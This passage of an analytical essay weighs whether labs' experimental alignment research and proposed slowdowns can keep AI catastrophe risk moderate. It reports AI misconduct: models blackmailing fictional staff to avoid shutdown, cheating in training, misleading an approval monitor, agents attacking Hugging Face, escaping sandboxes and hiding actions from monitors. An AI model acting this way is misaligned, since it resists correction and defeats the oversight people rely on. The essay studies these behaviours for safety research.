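Successful experiments cut the overall risk from 36% to 20%, and 16 of the remaining 20 points come from the pessimistic scenario. Someone who gave that scenario a 60% chance and the others 20% each would put the risk at about 50%, even if she expected experiments to help just as much in the other two. Two people who expect AGI in the same year and value the same research can therefore still give very different estimates of the risk.

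Good results from tests on today's models should make the pessimistic scenario seem less likely, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic warned that even in the worst cases, alignment might seem to be going well until very powerful AI exists. Suppose the tests would go well 90% of the time in the first two scenarios and 70% of the time in the pessimistic one. Good results would lower the chance of the pessimistic scenario only from 20% to 16%. If the tests would go well just 10% of the time in that scenario, the same results would lower it to about 3%.

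In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He gave the lower figure even assuming that alignment research made no further progress. He thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected.

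### The argument in steps

Amodei developed the premise in two essays, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Together with the 2023 document, they support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably predict from first principles how a trained model will behave, so researchers have to observe real ones.
2. Existing models already deceive, cheat and blackmail in some experiments, which gives researchers early forms of dangerous behaviour to study.
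3. Once researchers know what causes a behaviour, they can change the training and check whether the behaviour stops.
4. Each generation of models resembles the last closely enough for most of these lessons to carry over.
5. Tools for looking inside a model can reveal whether it is aligned or only behaves well in tests.
6. Developers who do this work can therefore reach powerful AI with a much lower risk of misalignment than developers who don't.

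There is now a good deal of evidence for the first three steps, which describe ordinary science. The fourth and fifth are more doubtful, and they determine how much that evidence should lower estimates of the conditional risk. If lessons from earlier models stop applying once models become dangerous, a long record of successfully correcting those earlier models offers little protection.

### Is power-seeking inevitable?

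In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI, which he compares to a country of geniuses, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. His moderate estimate therefore depends on how likely such a system is to try, not on a belief that it would be too weak to succeed.

He rejects the view that AI will simply do as it is told, because models have already behaved too often in ways nobody asked for. He also rejects an old argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. According to that argument, a model trained to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, learns to seek power in general because power helps with nearly all of them. The model would then treat the real world as one more task and take power from people.

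Amodei thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He says the argument contains a hidden assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal and chooses every action purely for its results. Anthropic's research suggests instead that a model picks up many humanlike motivations and characters, which he calls personas, by learning from vast amounts of human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

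On this view, disaster could still happen in many ways. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. Training could also give it a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person, or one that enjoys power. Amodei concludes that misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable "from first principles", but is "a real risk with a measurable probability".

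Critics say he misdescribes the argument he rejects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the passage about a single narrow goal a clear straw man. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, as explaining that people use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it is simple. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous, since power would help it get all of them.

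Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes no difference. But Amodei also claims that a model may keep humanlike habits about how to act, whatever its goals are. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow these habits, because he thinks they are ways of coping with limited ability and people drop them when they become very good at something. He adds that an AI guided by virtues or rules would still find reasons to gain power. Pessimists thus argue that greater ability will lead an AI to pursue results ruthlessly. Amodei calls this a hidden assumption, so he never answers the argument for it.

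Mowshowitz's claim is a prediction about systems that don't exist, and he gives no evidence that training can't preserve good habits as ability grows. Amodei's criticism of the pessimists' proof also does little to support a moderate estimate, since a catastrophe that isn't inevitable can still be likely. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that Amodei's argument reverses the burden of proof. He thinks developers should have to show that their project won't destroy the world, instead of waiting for definitive proof that it will.

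### Blackmail, cheating and automated audits

In 2025, Anthropic tested how models would behave if they could act on their own and something blocked their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which uses a version of Anthropic's account as study material, describes the results. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a person's death. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use at the time. According to Amodei, when researchers told Claude in one experiment that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown.

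Anthropic then found a fairly simple remedy. Jan Leike, who leads its alignment science team, described it in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His colleagues made examples of good behaviour for the model to learn from, practice situations for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the system that scores the model's answers. This kind of misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and stayed there in later models.

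Another experiment had a result that would have been hard to predict from theory. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then, in Amodei's account, decided it must be a "bad person" and began behaving destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat without coming to see itself as bad.

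This supports the case for experiment, since few people would have thought of that remedy without seeing the failure. It also suggests that many similar problems may remain. Some critics say such tests entrap a model by putting it in artificial situations where bad behaviour is the obvious response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain situations that encourage misbehaviour just as obviously, and that developers notice only afterwards. He points out that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments.

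Leike reports that models also improved more generally. Anthropic measures this with automated audits. One AI model puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as a shutdown it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

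This progress came while developers were using more reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the pessimistic prediction that more of it would make models more ruthless because it rewards results. Early models trained with a lot of it did behave badly. OpenAI's o3 lied often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on software tests. Leike was worried enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well".

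Tests have become harder to interpret, however, because models are increasingly aware of being tested. Leike thinks this awareness explains only a minor part of Claude's progress. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and less misaligned. But Leike couldn't vouch for other companies' models, and six months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has also reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

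Anthropic's overall risk ratings sound reassuring but are not very informative. The company rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Opus 5.5. A more capable model can deserve a higher risk rating even if it misbehaves no more often, because its misbehavior can do more damage. The ratings also describe models that people can still retrain or switch off, whereas Amodei's 25% estimate was about AI's effect on the whole future.

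*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, takes a similar view of the present and, despite its title, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaved half as often as the old one but could do ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm would be five times as great.

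### Can AI do the experiments?

Researchers have limited time to propose a correction, train a model with it and check that it works. If AI can do this work, alignment research might speed up along with other work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the idea on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and invasion of privacy.

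Five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. They read the research literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. The rules barred the agents from making the small model imitate a stronger one, and another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code to check that they complied.

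Three to five existing tests measured progress on each problem, and the researchers scored every test by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

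According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are much better evidence than a high score on the original tests alone, because the agents might have found a trick that worked only on those tests.

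Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in the field, and they had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

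The contest favored the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning result was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The agents' low cost is a better reason for optimism. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour, so a laboratory can afford to try many of the agents' ideas even if most are worse than a good researcher's.

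The monitoring software found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the software that approved its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might have tampered with the scoring.

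The results also depended on having several good tests. When the agents worked to improve a model's score on only one test, the correction did not carry over to others. Researchers have no tests for dangers they haven't yet noticed, and Chen and colleagues list such unknown failures among the main limits of their approach.

### Looking inside a model

Because a model might be faking good behaviour in tests, researchers also need evidence that doesn't depend on how it behaves. Amodei hopes to get it from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, since the answer may tell you something but you can't rely on it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find a tendency to lie or seek power even in a model that had never shown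 one.

Researchers can already identify features, patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can also trace some of the steps from one idea to the next. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model activates its feature for Texas and then the one for Austin. In one exercise, a team gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

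The scan is far from complete. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found would be at most 3% of them. To rule out a hidden motive, researchers would need confidence that it wasn't among the concepts they hadn't found.

By January 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to check new models before release. Amodei reports that its researchers also altered a test model's beliefs so that it no longer thought it was being evaluated, and that the model became more misaligned. Although this result is worrying, it makes the method look promising, because it exposed something an ordinary test would have missed.

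Amodei also says a laboratory could spoil the scan by training on its results. He compares the scan to a final exam, which is useful only if students haven't seen the questions. If developers train a model until its scan looks good, they may teach it to look good without removing the problem. Even if they only use the results to adjust training, each adjustment makes the scan a less independent test.

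His own dates are the biggest problem for this part of the argument. In April 2025 he was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he wrote that the country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both dates are right, powerful AI may exist for years before anyone can check it properly. Anthropic had a more modest goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, but a hidden motive could be among the problems missed.

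Amodei saw this problem and called it a race. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anyone who shares his short timeline can't count on the scan being finished in time, and must rely more on training and behavioural tests, which the scan was supposed to check.

### Lessons that fail when they matter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the main objection to the whole approach in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people may not survive the failure of a superintelligence. Developers can experiment as often as they like on models they control, but the methods they learn must then work the first time on a model that could escape correction. That ability is what makes the model dangerous, and the earlier models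 will have lacked it.

Researchers might discover that a model not quite able to escape their laboratory pretends to share their goals during training. They might find out why, correct it, test the model thoroughly, and then use the same methods on a much more capable successor. Being right about the first model wouldn't help them with the successor if it could recognise tests that fooled the first and its plans were too complicated for its supervisors to follow.

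Amodei accepts part of this. He expects hidden problems in training to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then act in many more ways, including hiding what it does. He also doubts that different AI systems would keep one another in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same fault might affect most of them.

Empiricists reply that AI capabilities may not jump suddenly. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, has written that developers can fail at alignment "many times and still be OK", as Transformer reports. He doubts that any one model will suddenly become powerful enough to overcome everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been smooth. Evan Hubinger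 adds that researchers can practise on "model organisms", models they deliberately misalign to study the problem safely.

Smooth progress would give researchers more relevant experience, but they could still lose control without noticing. Suppose each model is 10% harder to correct than the last. Each step is small, but at some point the existing methods stop working, and developers find out only when they try to correct a model and fail. To fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, empiricists have to show that developers would recognise this point before reaching it, or could recover after passing it.

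A short timeline also limits the number of attempts. Stewart complains that Amodei predicts superhuman AI within years while suggesting there is enough time for trial and error. But a year or two isn't obviously too short. Anthropic improved Claude's alignment twice in the six months between May and November 2025. At that rate, researchers would have four to eight more rounds of improvement in one to two years. If AI speeds up its own development, they may get more rounds but less time to understand the results of each. Leike himself warns that rapid self-improvement might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

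### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Leike has a more ambitious reply to the objection. He thinks people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. It would be about as capable as its supervisors, who are experts in the same work and could read and understand what it did. He argues that if people could eventually have worked out how to align superintelligence, this AI can too.

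This would make the first task easier, but people would still have to know whether the AI's research was right. Leike calls alignment research a "hard fuzzy task", one in which success is difficult to judge. His team spent much of 2025 looking for better ways to supervise such tasks but made little progress. He proposes breaking the research into measurable parts, letting the AI try many ideas, and having it repeat the most interesting experiments.

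A reader commenting on Leike's essay pointed out a weakness in this plan. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because different people make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model might make the same mistake and approve one another's work. Repeating an experiment would expose a lucky result, but not a bad assumption that all the copies shared. Leike's plan therefore needs people, or sufficiently different AI systems, to check judgments as well as results.

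Leike says that researchers are still working on alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce. The success against blackmail depended on this. People could recognise blackmail, so they could write examples of better behaviour and check whether the model improved. They might be unable to write such examples for a system whose actions they couldn't understand. Most of the work on the ten failures has the same limit, and it used a strong model to correct much weaker ones, whereas supervising superintelligence would require weaker supervisors to correct a stronger system.

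Two experiments come closer. In one, Anthropic found that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The setup imitates people supervising something more capable than themselves. But researchers can check the answers in such an experiment, which they may be unable to do with a superintelligence.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

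That is impressive, but the comparison may overstate Sonnet 5's success, because it chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The two models differed only slightly in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. A human-level researcher trying to align a superintelligence would face a far larger gap, unless many intermediate models each aligned the next. Any error that one of them passed on could then reach every later model.

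Anthropic found that teams of AI agents reached more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which applies more directly to a country of geniuses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did more together than any of them could have done alone. Most of the encouraging results come from tests of one model at a time, so they may overstate how well a large group would behave.

Experiments may also take longer on more capable models. The agents in the study of ten failures could train and test a small model quickly, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, on which developers get quicker feedback. Experiments might still find the answers, but possibly only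 after a laboratory had built the model they were needed for.

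## Can the laboratories slow down when safety requires it?

If a safety experiment takes longer than building the next model, a laboratory has to delay the model until it has the results. Amodei calls this pacing, meaning that companies would keep developing AI but slow its capability gains enough for safety work to keep up.

The difficulty of slowing down depends on who has to do it. A single laboratory can simply decide to wait. Competing laboratories need either to trust each other or to be bound by the same rule, and rival governments need an agreement that lets each check whether the others are complying.

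### How much time can anyone give up?

Anyone who thinks rushed AGI would probably end in disaster can give a moderate estimate only by expecting a slowdown long enough to matter.

A laboratory's lead over its competitors limits how long it can slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei puts US laboratories a few months apart and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a laboratory waits longer than its lead, a competitor reaches the dangerous level first, and the risk then depends on how careful that competitor is.

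Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if AGI arrives with no slowdown. The table shows how much a well-used delay would lower that risk at two of the illustrative rates from earlier.

| Who slows down | Time gained | Risk if each year cuts it by a fifth | Risk if each year halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 50% | 50% |
| One US laboratory | 3 months | 47% | 42% |
| All US laboratories | 6–12 months | 45–40% | 35–25% |
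| US and Chinese laboratories | 2 years | 32% | 12.5% |

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his account of how far ahead the leading laboratories are, one laboratory can't gain that much time by slowing down alone, and all the US laboratories together could gain a year at most. To get more, China would have to slow down too, or the United States would have to lengthen its lead. So someone who starts from a high estimate of risk can't reach a moderate one by relying on a single careful company.

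### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training twice since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, along with a shift of resources towards safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

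The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

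OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This standard is modest because it allows for routes that take more effort. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself decided when to stop training and when it was safe to resume.

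Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision fits Altman's statement earlier that month, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. But shelving a release doesn't stop development. By about the end of November, according to Diario TI, OpenAI had rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at a high level for self-improvement.

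OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and we have no reason to doubt it. But the two pauses together lasted about 25 days. If each added year cut the risk by a fifth, 25 days would lower a 50% risk to about 49%. This may understate the benefit, because a day spent repairing a known flaw probably reduces risk more than an average day of delay. Both pauses also followed failures that people had already noticed, and some dangers may appear without warning.

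### Anthropic's lost pledge and its later delay

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

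The change is reasonable if a pause would only let a less careful company move ahead, but it also removes the promise when people would most want it. US laboratories are a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead, and the race could be even closer when AI is near the dangerous level.

Anthropic has nevertheless paused some work since then. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In November, it delayed the main training of its next frontier model from that month to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects. Anthropic has also found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems,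 according to Diario TI, and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal.

Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the company also postponed general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

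Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the premise than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted before a failure forced it to. It also acted without the kind of lead that its policy had made a condition for pausing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. All four came out before Amodei announced the delay, so they aren't evidence of how Google will respond to it.

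The delay has limits. Smaller research projects are continuing, and on 9 November Anthropic announced two improved models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Amodei also presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could abandon them as it did its earlier pledge.

Shareholders' first reaction to the six-week delay was favourable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or expected six weeks to cost very little. They could react quite differently to a year's delay.

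Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. The promise would be much more credible if Anthropic published which test result would trigger a halt, especially now that the company has withdrawn an earlier promise.

### Getting competitors to slow down together

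At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" so that society could get the transition right, but that this would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline and wished they had five to ten years. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between "me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

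By September he had a plan that went beyond an understanding between two men. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
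2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

The evaluators matter because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same. Amodei compares them to government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

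Other executives responded quickly. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

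Zuckerberg's position would work if every company could reliably tell from its own tests when to wait. But if each company judges only its own models, the least cautious one can keep going and put pressure on the rest. If five companies each had a 90% chance of keeping a voluntary promise to slow down, independently of one another, the chance that all five would keep it would be only about 59%. Amodei likewise argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

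According to thezvi, the evaluators have already received less access than promised, partly because the laboratories have intellectual property to protect. Diario TI, relaying TechCrunch, gives an example: METR reported that the speed of Anthropic's capability progress had nearly doubled over the past year, mainly because the company was using its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Even if an evaluator learns enough to reassure itself, competitors who can't see the evidence must still decide whether to trust Anthropic.

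The law is also an obstacle to an agreement. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. He doesn't name the laws, but competition law is an obvious difficulty because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. An agreement to delay more capable models could protect both the public and the companies' profits, and a court might find it hard to separate these effects.

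### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

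OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If that chance rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so a lower number means a better model.

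Developers could all report their models' perplexity, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Pachocki, who introduced the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its own private code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could make a model more capable without changing its perplexity by giving it more time to reason, better tools or hundreds of copies of itself to work with.

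OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should lie, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI still wouldn't know this under a voluntary standard that nobody verifies.

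### Amodei's legal speed limit

Amodei's demands on government have grown quickly. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought that more aggressive measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", and five months later he proposed some.

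*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law for frontier companies with five elements:

1. Companies assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before its release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
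3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to develop further frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A qualified agency sets the thresholds.

Regulating internal use would be a large change from Amodei's proposal in June, which concerned deployment. Such regulation would cover unreleased systems like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

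The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if AI could train its own successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. That would allow 26 generations a year, so for now the wait mainly gives researchers two weeks to study a new model before that model helps build another.

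Limiting the number of generations doesn't limit how much better each one is. A company might also try to avoid the rule by making a series of improvements, each too small to count as "much more capable". The capability thresholds would help with both problems, but Amodei has proposed no values for them. Until somebody does, we can't tell whether his law would slow development by a month or by several years.

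Critics disagree about whether the plan does too much or too little. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei gives officials a kill switch without explaining how to keep those officials in check. He also suspects that regulating the largest laboratories would let them write the rules. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams reports Casar as saying that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal.

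Anthropic's lobbying also raises doubts about whether the company wants strong regulation. According to TechCrunch, as cited by Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes. Since Amodei thinks companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, the bills Anthropic supports are better evidence of its intentions than his essays.

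### Washington and Beijing

At Davos, the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

The US government hasn't tried to negotiate a slowdown. Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On the same day, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

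The accord could still make a later slowdown easier, though it doesn't require anyone to train a model more slowly. Amodei says it recommends industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. If Congress passed a speed limit, auditors already inside the companies could check compliance.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue about the technology. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't give either side more time before AGI.

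Amodei's alternative to an agreement is to slow China's progress by restricting its access to chips. At Davos he compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea for the sake of Boeing's profits. In his November essay he also calls for limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres. Diario TI reports that Nvidia suspended shipments to South-East Asia because of new US rules on remote access to chips.

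If such controls lengthened the American lead from nine months to eighteen, US laboratories could slow down for a year and still finish first. That would give Amodei much of the time he wants without needing China's consent. But this works only if the companies use the lead to slow down, and Trump has said he doesn't want them to. The controls may also make a later agreement harder, since China has little reason to accept a slowdown that preserves its rival's advantage.

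### If others will build it anyway

The lab leaders say that the risk depends on people's choices, but they also justify continuing by saying that others would build AI if they stopped. It is hard to accept both claims without qualification, because if competition prevents any lab from stopping, it may also prevent any lab from slowing down.

A careful laboratory can have reason both to keep racing and to want a rule that makes everyone slow down. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if all the laboratories race and 15% if they all slow down. If only the careful ones slow down, a careless competitor gets ahead and the risk is 35%. A careful laboratory that can't influence the others should then keep racing, because 30% is better than 35%. It should also want the rule, because that would halve the risk.

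The argument that others would build AI anyway can justify staying in the race, but it can't justify resisting a rule that binds every laboratory. Amodei is consistent on this point, since he asks for binding law. His reasoning also implies that a laboratory can't reduce the risk of catastrophe to 15% by acting alone, so anyone who gives that estimate is predicting that the others will cooperate or be forced to.

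Hassabis made a similar admission at Davos. He called the technical risk "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but added that we might not have them. He said that making the systems safe will be much harder if separate projects race one another. His confidence in the science therefore depends on time and space that he and Google can't secure by themselves.

Amodei also argues that competition, though it can push companies to cut corners, can create a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they help a company win. Anthropic asks new employees who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

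The clearest recent example in his favour is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators only requires a company to give up some secrecy and convenience, while slowing down may let competitors overtake it. Competition spreads safety practices that require little sacrifice, but it could discourage those that require more. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because of what competitors might do. No other company has yet matched Anthropic's six-week delay, although it is too soon to expect much.

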